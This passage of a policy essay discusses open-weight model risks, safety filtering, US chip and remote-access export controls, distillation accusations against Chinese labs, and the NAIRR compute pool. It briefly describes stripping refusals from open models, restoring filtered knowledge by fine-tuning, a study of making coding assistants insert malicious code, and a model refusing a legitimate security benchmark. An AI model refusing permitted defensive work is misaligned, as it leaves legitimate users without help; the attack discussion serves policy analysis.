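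When one group decides to publish a model, everyone bears the risk of misuse, and public programmes often require publication. Publishing a general-purpose model such as Apertus adds little risk because better ones are already available. But a specialised model might outperform all others in one narrow field while scoring badly on general tests. Assessors therefore have to compare a new model with existing ones on each dangerous ability separately.

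A fully open release also includes the training recipe, data and code. In the terms of Pilz and colleagues, this improves f_a for everyone, including people who would misuse it. The Apertus team's changes made training 30 to 40 per cent more efficient in small tests, which is equivalent to only a few months of ordinary progress if costs fall threefold each year. Publishing a general method like this seems well worth it. That judgement would not extend to publishing a data set assembled to teach a model about dangerous pathogens, even if the model trained on it performed badly.

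Licences offer little protection against misuse. A university can forbid harmful uses in the terms of a release, but it would have trouble discovering violations, let alone stopping them. Özcan and colleagues give the example of Meta, whose models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes although its licence prohibited this.

Theft matters mainly when a model is too risky to publish. Stealing a model that everyone will be able to download next month gives the thief only a few weeks' lead. But if a programme funds a risky model and then withholds it, the university has to protect the weights for as long as they remain dangerous. Pilz and colleagues list competitors, states and major terrorist groups among the possible thieves. Few computing centres that serve thousands of outside users have had to defend against all of those, so it may be wiser not to train such a model there.

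### Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

All this would matter less if open models helped defenders at least as much as attackers, as Microsoft and the other signatories of the July 2026 letter on open weights believe they do. They concede that developers can't control weights once they are released and that altered versions are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and simulate attacks. They expect that the more teams have such models, the more flaws they will find and repair. They also expect outsiders who can examine a model to find its weaknesses and develop safeguards for it, much as programmers do with open-source software.

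Their best example is Hugging Face, one of the signatories, which used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during an attack that involved OpenAI's models. In *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*, Wei (2026) takes the case as evidence that closed models are not inherently safer. SaferAI's unfinished test also supports this point. If Claude Opus 4.7 refuses to help a safety organisation with a hacking benchmark, it may also refuse to help a hospital's security staff test their own network. An open-weight model would help them, and nobody could withdraw it during an emergency.

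Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a criminal gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot. Once a flaw is found, defenders have to write a fix, test that it breaks nothing else, and install it on every affected machine, since an attacker needs only one that is still unfixed. This is hard for the many hospitals that run old equipment their staff are afraid to update.

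Developers can give defenders a head start without publishing weights. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. On a smaller scale, Z.ai gave chosen security partners early access to GLM-5.3 and delayed releasing the weights by two weeks for safety work. Two weeks is very little time to repair widely used software. In both schemes the company decides which defenders get early access, so a small charity or a hospital in a poor country may have to wait for the open version.

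Defenders with access to the best closed models should keep some advantage. In October 2026, the eight highest-ranked models on a leading comparison site were all closed, according to *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026). But by AISI's figure, defenders have four to seven months to use that advantage before a similar ability becomes available without the same safeguards.

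Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but they warned against treating this as proof of safety. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that on 6 October 2026, more than a month after the model's release, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert knew of no serious attack publicly attributed to GLM-5.3. Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models.

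By the end of the month Lambert was less sure. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes "Black October", a rush of critical vulnerability disclosures that included flaws in PHP, a programming language behind a large share of the world's websites. He treats it as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. But the researchers who reported the PHP flaws had used OpenAI's and Google's models in their audits, and they were trying to get the flaws repaired. The episode is evidence that AI has made flaws much easier to find, but weak evidence that open weights are to blame.

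The lack of known attacks is also weaker evidence than it seems. When someone uses a closed model to attack a company, the developer may have a record of the requests, but nobody except the attacker has one if he runs a downloaded model on his own computer. Some attacks with GLM-5.3 could have happened without anyone else learning which model was involved.

Defending against attacks may be harder in biology than in computer security. In Anthropic's reply to the letter, Dario Amodei rejects the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thinks the opposite is at least as likely. He worries that capable models could let people quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials. Defence would take years even in the best case, he argues, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up the development of Covid-19 vaccines. A software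 company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, but a vaccine has to be invented, tested, manufactured and given to people. Pilz and colleagues similarly suggest that even a very good protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a slightly weaker model.

Amodei presents this as a worry and wants testing before release to settle whether it is justified. The danger may be smaller than he fears, since a would-be attacker still needs a laboratory, materials and practical skill. Governments can also make the physical steps harder. Pilz and colleagues suggest controlling laboratory equipment and checking orders for synthetic DNA, which would help even if the knowledge had already spread. Still, the signatories' argument about hacking doesn't carry over to biology, and success in defending computer networks would be little evidence of how much risk a pathogen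 poses.

Amodei would make the tests compulsory for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He welcomes industry proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. This exemption would make sense for Apertus, but it could also cover a small biology model trained on a public machine, where a check would be most useful. Defining "capable" as capable in the model's own field would avoid this. A public computing programme could also review biology projects of any size before awarding them computing time.

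### Making open models safer

Developers may be able to publish a model that never learned the most dangerous material, rather than having to choose between publishing a dangerous model and withholding it. Conventional safety training teaches a finished model to refuse, but the knowledge is still in the weights, and someone who removes the refusals can get at it. Developers can also filter the data before pre-training, removing documents on, say, making a pathogen more infectious. Someone who later removes the refusals can then get much less of this knowledge from the model.

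An attacker who has the documents that were filtered out of the training data can fine-tune the model on them or paste them into a question. Filtering should work best for knowledge that is rare and separate from everything else. Parts of biology may qualify, but hacking mostly doesn't, because much of the knowledge needed to break programs is ordinary knowledge of how they work. A filter can also remove so much virology that the model is useless to doctors, or too little to justify the confidence people place in it.

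To find the right balance, researchers have to train two new models, one on the full data and one on the filtered data, and compare them on dangerous and ordinary questions. They should also fine-tune both on the filtered-out subject to see how much extra training it takes to restore the knowledge.

If each model has 7 billion parameters and is trained on 500 billion tokens, the rule of thumb gives 6 × 7 × 10⁹ × 5 × 10¹¹, or 2.1 × 10²² FLOP, per model. That takes about 15,000 GPU-hours at 40 per cent of an H100's peak speed. The pair would need 30,000 GPU-hours, worth $60,000, and a study that compared several filters would need more. A typical academic with four GPUs would have to wait most of a year for just the two basic runs. A public programme could run dozens of such studies with the computing time used to train Apertus.

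Amodei also mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on modular training as a promising way to make open-weight models safer. If developers could confine dangerous knowledge to one module, they could publish the rest of the model and restrict that module to approved researchers. They would not have to choose between a model that helps virologists and one that is safe to release. This approach would require training runs, because the separation has to happen while the model learns.

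Other companies are adding safeguards that run separately from the model. The French company Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that screens text and images against rules written in plain language. It helps a school or business that wants to run an open-weight model responsibly, but it doesn't stop an attacker, who can leave it switched off.

Outside researchers need open weights for some of this work, as AISI does for part of its own safety research. AISI concludes that no current approach guarantees safety, but that combining several could meaningfully reduce the risk. Özcan and colleagues propose that developers release a model more widely as they produce evidence that they can manage its risks. Developers are currently free to ignore such advice. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, and a university that worked out how to filter training data safely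 would still have to persuade companies like Z.ai to do it.

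## The argument that wider access helps rival states

Many officials and think tanks in Washington treat compute as the resource China is short of. Papers and skilled people cross borders easily, but only a few companies make advanced chips, and the US government can restrict whom most of them supply. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025), a Washington think tank, calls chips a chokepoint, along with advanced memory, the networks that link chips, and knowledge of how to build models. It argues that controls on these can delay China's training of frontier models, raise its costs, and give the United States time to put its own AI to use first. On this view, the US government should expand access to compute at home while restricting it abroad.

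A public compute programme partly conflicts with that policy. It widens access at home, but its users may include foreign citizens, and it often requires users to publish what they make. Once a model is published, people in China can get it as soon as people in the United States can.

### Why Amodei worries more about secret models

In his July 2026 statement for Anthropic, Dario Amodei fears most that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build stronger models than the United States has and use them to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He puts this danger ahead of attacks by criminals and terrorists, which he also discusses. His fear does not depend on whether the government publishes the models. The most dangerous model might be one that a company trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army, for its drones, and to the security ministry,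 for surveillance.

Amodei opposes a ban on Chinese open-weight models mainly because the Chinese army would still have its own model if American businesses stopped using Kimi K3. He would rather stop the sale of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and act against smuggling and large-scale distillation. He relies on scaling laws, the observed tendency of models to improve predictably as developers add compute and data. China makes few advanced chips, so he concludes that it cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips.

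The figures support his premise. If Chinese companies own about 5 per cent of the world's 17.1 million H100-equivalents, they have roughly 860,000, fewer than the 1.19 million that Anthropic alone was using at the end of 2025. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which is why American officials care so much about both.

But "cannot" is too strong, because better algorithms and model designs can also improve a model, as Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) points out. Moonshot says its changes made Kimi K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as its predecessor, according to *中国AI放大招后，美政府被曝要下黑手* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site 观察者网. American companies can use published improvements too, so China would need a large advantage that it kept secret, which would be hard, though not impossible,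 to do for long. An army could also benefit from AI without having the best general-purpose model, since a drone may need only a small, specialised one.

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Amodei's opposition to a ban is some evidence against this, since a ban would protect Anthropic from cheap competitors. But the chip controls and action against distillation that Anthropic supports also hold back those competitors, so it has a commercial interest in them.

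### Buying chips and renting them

The United States has been tightening its export controls on advanced chips since October 2022. Exporters need a licence to supply these chips to China, or to a company elsewhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. Smugglers try to get round the controls. Forlini reports that in July 2026 Taiwan detained an Nvidia employee on suspicion of helping to export servers illegally to China.

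Until November 2026, a Chinese company could rent the same chips in another country instead of smuggling them. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a note by the law firm Wiley, traces this to 2009. That year the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, decided that providing computing power over a network was not an export. It confirmed this in 2014. It took a similar view of software that foreigners used on an American server without downloading it.

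The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that will provide a "significant" amount of compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. Officials will judge applications case by case. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products or videos for customers.

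Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by another law firm, gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. To get a chip's score, one multiplies its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 working on 16-bit numbers scores about 15,800, so the threshold comes to:

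12,000,000 ÷ (989 × 16) ≈ 758 H100s

At 40 per cent of peak speed, 758 H100s would perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year. That is more than it took to train Apertus, but about a fiftieth of the estimate for training Grok 4. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough computing power in one place, without a licence, to train a respectable mid-sized model, but not one close to the frontier.

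The rule counts linked data centres as one, but a company could still rent smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected ones. This wouldn't suit a large pre-training run, but it would be adequate for small experiments or for serving customers. The rule also depends on data centres finding out who owns their customers, which is difficult if a Chinese company rents through a chain of foreign firms. It hasn't been in force long enough to show whether it works.

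The same rule also affects public computing in countries that are not rivals. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where the Bureau sees a high risk that someone will pass them on to China. The rule exempts shipments to American companies if the exporter files certain reports. A Brazilian university that wants its own AI supercomputer therefore has to wait for an American official to approve the sale, while an American cloud company can build a data centre nearby without a licence.

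### The dispute over distillation

Distillation helps a company with few chips partly get around the chip controls. In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published the fullest official accusation, an advisory titled *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models through millions of requests, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

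According to the agencies, the companies shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers and used a grey market of resellers, known as transfer stations, to get round American companies' regional restrictions. They also collected models' step-by-step reasoning, which is useful for teaching another model to reason. Moonshot allegedly used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

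Judging by the amount of data involved, distillation seems to play a smaller role than the agencies suggest when they call it the core of these companies' strategy. Billions of tokens from a better model would help a lot with post-training, which took about 45 billion tokens for Olmo 3, but a company would still need its own data and many chips for pre-training. This fits Amodei's view that distillation can bring Chinese models within a few months of American ones but cannot put them ahead.

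Some of the details are puzzling. The agencies list Grok 4 among the models DeepSeek used to train V3 and R1, but xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, six months after R1. The list makes sense only if it covers later updates of DeepSeek's models. The Moonshot list includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had itself published as an open-weight model. These oddities don't disprove the broader accusation, but they are reason to be cautious about the details.

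China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). A spokesperson described distillation as a common, neutral technique, said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and accused the United States of trying to preserve a monopoly in computing power and data. The ministry offered talks but threatened countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

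The agencies accept that distillation can be legitimate. They object to companies evading restrictions to copy closed models, and the ministry's defence that everybody distils does not address that objection. The objection does not apply to distilling a model that its developer has published for anyone to use.

American companies will find it hard to stop unauthorised distillation without affecting other users. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told PBS that picking it out among legitimate requests is like searching for needles in a haystack. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic now prevents users from editing a conversation's history, which makes its models' reasoning harder to extract.

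The agencies would also have companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. A scientist who opens a new account and sends 10,000 prompts to study a model's biases could easily look like a distiller. If the company altered its answers without telling her, she would publish results based on answers that ordinary customers don't get.

### The proposal to ban Chinese models

On 20 July 2026, four days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* reported that the administration might ban the most advanced Chinese models. According to 观察者网's account of the Axios report, the Commerce Department circulated draft rules in 2025 that would have used its supply-chain powers against Chinese open models, but officials who worried about stifling innovation blocked the rules. The White House had also considered letting American companies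 use Chinese models only if they could guarantee security and accepted liability for leaked data.

Another option was to put Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that exporters need a licence to supply with American technology. That would make it harder for Moonshot to buy from American companies. It would not in itself forbid American companies from running Kimi K3, though many would probably stop anyway to avoid trouble.

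Uko (2026) notes in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* that downloadable weights could make an outright ban almost impossible to enforce. The companies most likely to obey would be those that had used a banned model for ordinary work because it was cheap.

The proposal soon lost momentum. On 24 July, Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that the administration wanted to preserve open models while taking a hard line on China. British and American government testers had just found Kimi K3 significantly worse at hacking than other frontier models, which weakened the security case for an urgent ban. The White House's AI framework then left out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Zhou writes that by mid-October the government had neither banned the models nor put their developers on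 the Entity List over distillation.

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help after a developer has published weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are the obvious one, because a downloaded model needs hardware to run. At one byte each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 2.8 terabytes, which fills the memory of 35 H100s with 80 gigabytes apiece. Chip controls won't stop a determined group from getting 35 chips, but they can limit how many copies of the model a state runs at once and how much further it trains them.

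Governments can also act before publication. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security under President Biden, would have controlled exports of the weights of certain advanced closed models, but not open weights. The Trump administration never enforced it, and the November 2026 rule formally removed that control. Just Security explains that controls on open models would be very disruptive because developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model, and it would no longer be open in any useful sense.

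The government has restricted access to closed models by other means. The June 2026 directive that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 required a licence for foreign users, even those inside the United States. Khawam explains that Americans also lost access only because the company could not check users' nationalities in real time.

### What restrictions cost

Some critics think restrictions will help China more than they hurt it. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, warns that if the United States abandoned open models, the rest of the world would use Chinese ones, because closed American models would not suit customers who want cheap models they can modify. Hedlin wants the government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety.

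This is a good argument against restricting American open models. It applies less directly to a ban on Chinese ones, since a company in Kenya could keep using Qwen even if the United States banned it. But a ban would deprive American start-ups and universities of cheap models, and according to the ATOM Project, there are too few strong American open models to replace them.

Restrictions can also encourage rivals to develop substitutes. DW links China's turn towards open models to the American chip controls, which led Chinese companies to build on "good enough" technology. Just Security accepts that controls delay a rival and make the frontier harder to reach, but argues that they can no longer determine who leads. FDD also claims only that controls cause delay, so the disagreement is about how much a delay is worth. If the next few years of AI will settle a lasting military advantage, as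 Amodei fears, even one year could matter a great deal. If progress continues for decades and ideas spread freely, a year's delay may not justify pushing customers towards Chinese suppliers.

Foreign researchers may bear much of the burden of controls. Many advanced models come from international teams, as Tech Policy Press points out, and American universities do well partly because they attract talented people from abroad. Broad or ambiguous controls could lead those people to work elsewhere. A university whose lawyers are unsure of the rules might also exclude foreign students from a project they could legally join.

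### How China treats its own open models

China's government encourages open models but can stop their release. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for open source and sharing, which some observers took to mean that China would keep publishing its best models whatever the risk. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi also called for AI to be secure and controllable, and thinks Beijing has not decided how to balance these aims. Beijing could have blocked the release of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, so officials evidently found the risks acceptable.

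Releasing models openly has put Chinese technology into products around the world and helped Chinese start-ups attract investors and staff. It also suits companies that are short of chips, because customers can run the models on their own hardware while the developer uses its chips to train new ones. American chip controls may therefore have encouraged the open releases that worry American officials.

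Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will make Beijing change course, because the best models need expensive hardware and the authorities already watch the Chinese internet closely. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more plausible trigger. GLM-5.3's ability to build working exploits makes this more likely, since Chinese hospitals and banks also run software with flaws.

In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. A new open model might still need a licence, however, which would let Beijing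 hold it back. Countries that rely on Chinese open models therefore cannot be sure that the supply will continue.

### A foreign student on a national supercomputer

Suppose a Chinese doctoral student at an American university applies for time on a national supercomputer. She wants to test data filtering by training two models, one with and one without documents about dangerous pathogens. She needs 30,000 GPU-hours, or 64 H100s for about 20 days, and will publish the models and her results.

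The chip controls barely affect her, because the chips stay where they are. The remote-access rule covers companies headquartered in China or certain other countries, and she would be using the machine through an American university. Her 64 chips are also only a twelfth of the threshold. But if she had wanted to test Fable 5 while the June directive was in force, her nationality alone would have excluded her, even if she was working in Boston.

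China would gain no meaningful amount of compute from her award, because Chinese companies' own chips could supply 30,000 GPU-hours in about two minutes. Even 10 million GPU-hours, more than Switzerland allocated to Apertus 1.5, would take them half a day. Access to public supercomputers would not change the balance between the two countries because the machines are too small.

She would also gain skills that she might take home to China. The benefit to China would be small, because the engineers who built Kimi K3 already know far more about large training runs than she would learn from 64 chips. If she stayed in the United States, American laboratories would benefit instead. Her findings might also make Chinese models safer. Hedlin compares sharing safety methods with China to the United States sharing nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union.

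A public computing programme should be more suspicious of a student's application if a Chinese company is paying for the project and would receive the weights or data long before anyone else, because the programme would then be subsidising that company, whatever the student's nationality. It should also look more closely at any project to build an unusually capable hacking model, because even if an American student trained the model, the Chinese army could download it the day it was published.

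## The United States: a public office that pools other people's computers

The student who wants to test data filtering would probably apply to the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR). NAIRR owns no supercomputer, so it relies on federal agencies, universities and companies to offer time on their machines, credits for commercial cloud services, data sets and access to models. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds university research, leads the program and matches each researcher's request with a contributor that can meet it.

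A government can set up a pool like this quickly, because the machines already exist. Researchers also get more variety than a single purchase would offer. They can use one website to request Nvidia chips in Illinois, an unusual AI processor in Pittsburgh or credits for OpenAI's models. But NSF has to share out machine time without controlling how much will be available next year.

### From task force to operations centre

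Work on NAIRR began in 2020 with a federal task force. According to FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource*, the task force recommended a pilot in 2023, and President Biden set one up by executive order. NSF launched the two-year pilot in January 2024. President Trump later revoked Biden's order, but the pilot continued, and his administration's AI Action Plan recommended a permanent operations centre.

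In its call for bids, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, NSF asked for a "lean and sustainable" operation and said it would make a single award. On 1 September 2026 NSF announced that the San Diego Supercomputer Center would run the resource with the Texas Advanced Computing Center in Austin. The award is worth $35 million over five years, according to Bruch (2026) in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*.

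### One application, from request to award

*Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a talk for applicants, explains how the process worked in January 2026. If the student's supervisor applied for her 30,000 GPU-hours, the project would have to involve AI, and everyone on it would have to work through an eligible US-based organisation. The student's Chinese citizenship would matter only for a few restricted machines.

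The NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* list universities, non-profits, public bodies, and start-ups and small businesses with federal grants as eligible. The pilot does not pay for the research itself, so the supervisor needs another grant to cover the student's salary. He can choose among four kinds of award:

| Award | Purpose | Decision | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Most projects | Within three months | Up to 12 months |
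| Classroom | University courses and short training | Similar to research | Length of the course |
| Start-up | Testing code on one machine before a larger request | Within two weeks | Up to three months |
| Deep partnership | Working closely with a particular contributor | Varies | Varies |

He would do well to apply first for a start-up award, which requires an online form and at most one page of explanation. The student could then train a small model on the machine she hopes to use and measure its speed. Her estimate assumes that the chips reach 40 per cent of their peak speed. If they reach only 30 per cent, she needs 40,000 GPU-hours instead of 30,000, and it is much better to learn this before requesting the hours.

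The full request is three pages long. About one page covers the scientific goal and another the computing needs, with the calculation written out. The rest describes the team and any technical help it wants. He can request any number of hours. Dahan and colleagues warn that applicants often fail because they write the request like a grant proposal, don't show their calculations, or can't show that they have worked at a similar scale.

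At least two reviewers read each proposal, in roughly monthly rounds. They judge whether it fits the pilot's priorities, whether the method is feasible, whether the team has the right experience, and whether the project needs this much compute and can use it soon. The published criteria don't cover whether the finished model could help an attacker, even though this project concerns pathogens. Some researchers have proposed tiered access to NAIRR partly because of that risk.

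A matching committee, with a representative from every contributor, then finds machines for the successful proposals. It may offer fewer hours than the supervisor asked for, or a different machine. If he wants only government-funded machines, he can ask to keep his request hidden from the other contributors. Setting up accounts takes another one to three weeks. He then has 12 months to use the hours, and must file progress reports and make the research results openly available. The pilot's website lists his name and the award.

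Many awards are smaller than this one. NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* describes an award of 5,000 hours on a Texas machine to David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry. Dahan and colleagues' sample classroom request includes 3,000 GPU-hours, enough for 150 students to use 20 each on a final project.

The emphasis on experience makes sense, since a team that can't keep 64 chips busy will waste them. But it favours people who already have access to large machines. A professor with four GPUs can't easily prove she could manage 64, and a start-up award gives her only a few months to learn. OpenMined, a non-profit that contributes privacy software to the pilot, writes in *Two Years In* that under-resourced institutions are only a fraction of NAIRR's users. Allen and Taufer ask whether the permanent resource will reach these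 institutions, and whether their researchers will know how to use it.

### How much compute is in the pool

By September 2026 the pilot had supported about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states, up from 350 approved projects in April 2025. The pilot's compute is easy to overestimate. *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) still used CSET's 2024 estimate of about 5,000 H100-equivalents, but about 87.5 per cent of that was Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that was due to close in October 2024.

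Summit does not appear in Dahan and colleagues' January 2026 list of government-funded machines. The GPUs in that list add up as follows, if one converts each type at its peak speed:

| Chips | Number | Approximate H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| H100 and GH200 | 1,360 | 1,360 |
| A100 | about 900 | 285 |
| Older or slower GPUs | about 1,230 | 150 |
| Total | about 3,500 | 1,800 |

This total is about 0.01 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. Shared equally among 900 teams, it would come to two H100s each, though not all the teams are active at once. It excludes specialised AI processors and everything that companies contribute, but it counts each machine in full, while NAIRR usually gets only part of one.

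Delta and DeltaAI, two machines in Illinois, provide NAIRR projects with the equivalent of 2.6 million A100-hours a year, according to *Investing in the Future of Research* from ACCESS, an NSF programme that allocates time on scientific computers. The student's project would take nearly 4 per cent of those hours. The total provided is less than a fifth of what the machines' chips could deliver if they ran non-stop for NAIRR alone.

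Demand is much larger. OpenMined's *One Year In* reports that researchers had requested nearly 100 million GPU-hours by early 2025. If those were A100-hours, the unit NSF uses in its award statistics, Delta and DeltaAI would need about 38 years to supply them at that rate. Even if every GPU in the table ran only NAIRR projects, together they would supply about 50 million A100-hours a year.

The shortage looks milder when measured by projects rather than hours. By April 2025 NSF had received more than 600 requests and approved 350, according to a talk by the director of its research computing office (Antypas, 2025, *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure*). So a majority of applicants probably got something. Many of the missing hours must have come from very large requests, or from awards that were smaller than requested. Requests also overstate need somewhat, because there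 is no cap and no penalty for asking for more hours.

The pool's machines are scattered across the country, so the largest possible training run depends on the largest single machine. In January that was Vista, in Texas, with 608 chips. Vista could repeat Olmo 3's main pre-training run in about 67 days, but only if no one else used it. Antypas suggests that projects at the largest scales may need consortia. This limit matters much less than the shortage of computing hours for the middle-sized experiments where the scientific argument is strongest.

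### What the $35 million buys

The operations centre's funding pays for coordination. NSF calls the centre NAIRR's "operational backbone". Its staff will build and run the national website, bring in machines, data and models from contributors, train and support users, and gradually take over running the pilot.

Spread over five years, $35 million is $7 million a year. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would rent about 400 H100s around the clock but leave nothing to pay staff to help people use them. The same money would employ 35 people at $200,000 each, which is probably the better use of a sum this size. OpenMined learned in its first year as a contributor that listing resources on a website was not enough, because researchers needed training and continuing support.

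Even good staff can only share out chips that someone has bought, and the money for those comes from other budgets. NSF has used pilot funds to add 208 GH200 and 64 H200 chips to Delta and DeltaAI. It is also spending about $457 million on a much larger facility, led by the Texas centre, which Antypas expected to open in the 2027 fiscal year. In August 2026 NSF announced a further $100 million for regional hubs, in which states, universities, companies and charities would jointly provide compute and training.

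The Department of Energy has more chips to offer. In March 2026 its under-secretary for science, Dario Gil, told a meeting of university computing centres that universities lacked AI supercomputing capacity, according to CASC (2026), the association that held the meeting. The department was then installing two clusters of 10,000 GPUs each at national laboratories. If the chips in one of them were as fast as H100s, a tenth of the time on that cluster would increase the pool's 1,800 H100-equivalents by more than half. The operations centre can ask for such a share but cannot require one.

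NSF's budget is also uncertain. COSSA's *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026), from an association of social scientists, puts it at $8.75 billion for 2026. The president asked for $3.96 billion for 2027, and a House bill would provide $7 billion. Although the pool has dozens of contributors, a cut would hurt NAIRR in several ways, because NSF pays for the operations centre, many of the machines, and the grants that many applicants need before they can use the pool.

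### What companies give and what they gain

According to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*, 28 private contributors support the pilot alongside the federal agencies. Microsoft and IBM offer cloud computing, OpenAI and Anthropic offer access to their models, and Cerebras offers its AI hardware. Others provide software, data or training. By the end of March 2025, agencies had supported 266 projects and private contributors had supported 172; some projects received support from both. Antypas notes that the largest computing awards involved industry and the Department of Energy.

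These contributions are voluntary, so a company can stop. In January 2026 Dahan and colleagues listed six commercial cloud services. Three of them, from Nvidia, Amazon and Google, were "On Pause". They don't explain why, and a paused company may return. But an applicant that month could not get compute from Amazon or Google, two of the world's biggest cloud companies, even though both were still official partners.

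The damage depends on what a company withdraws. If Amazon's credits run out, NSF can move a training project to another company's chips or a university machine, though the researcher may lose weeks adapting her code and other projects will get less computing time. But a study of how OpenAI's models behave could not continue on another company's models if OpenAI stopped offering its own. The loss of Summit, a government supercomputer, was probably larger than any company's withdrawal so far. However, old machines close on a schedule, which NSF can plan for more easily than a company's decision to withdraw.

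Companies get several things in return. Students who learn on a company's cloud service may later choose it at work. Credits cost a provider less than their advertised price, at least when they are used on chips that would otherwise be idle. OpenMined is unusually open about its benefits, which include a growing network of users, an example to publish, and evidence that medical researchers want its kind of software. It is a non-profit, but a company would value the same things.

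Contributors also have some influence over the research, because in a deep partnership they help choose the projects. OpenMined says it reviewed several proposals and some were not a good fit. That is reasonable when its own staff will do part of the work. It would be more troubling if a model developer could steer its credits away from people who planned to study its failures. Applicants who need only government machines can protect themselves by hiding their requests from companies, but anyone who wants to test a closed model has to ask the company that owns it.

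Public machines in the pool are therefore more useful than one would expect from their chip counts. A team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette used NAIRR's supercomputers to study whether an attacker could make AI coding assistants insert malicious code into programs that looked normal. The National Deep Inference Fabric at Northeastern University uses DeltaAI to let scientists examine and alter the inner workings of very large models. The project gives them a form of structured access on a machine that no AI company controls.

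Companies' contributions still make the pool more useful. After the first year, NSF concluded that private partners gave researchers a much wider choice than public machines alone. Value capture is also a smaller danger here than on a national machine that trains start-ups' products, since most awards go to research whose results must be public. But the donors are not a substitute for public chips, because NSF cannot tell a researcher which of them will still be contributing in two years.

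### The bill to make it permanent

Congress has still not passed a law establishing NAIRR. NSF runs it under the agency's general powers, so a future director could shrink or close it without asking Congress. The CREATE AI Act would establish it in law. LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025) lists 26 Democratic and nine Republican sponsors for the House version, introduced in March 2025. The House science committee approved the bill by 29 votes to none on 25 June 2026, but the full House had not voted by early September.

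On 29 April 2026, four senators, two from each party, introduced a companion bill, the U.S. Senate's *Creating Resources for Every American To Experiment with Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026), which went to the commerce committee. Technology trade groups support the legislation and nobody prominent seems to oppose it, but earlier attempts failed to become law. If neither bill passes before this Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

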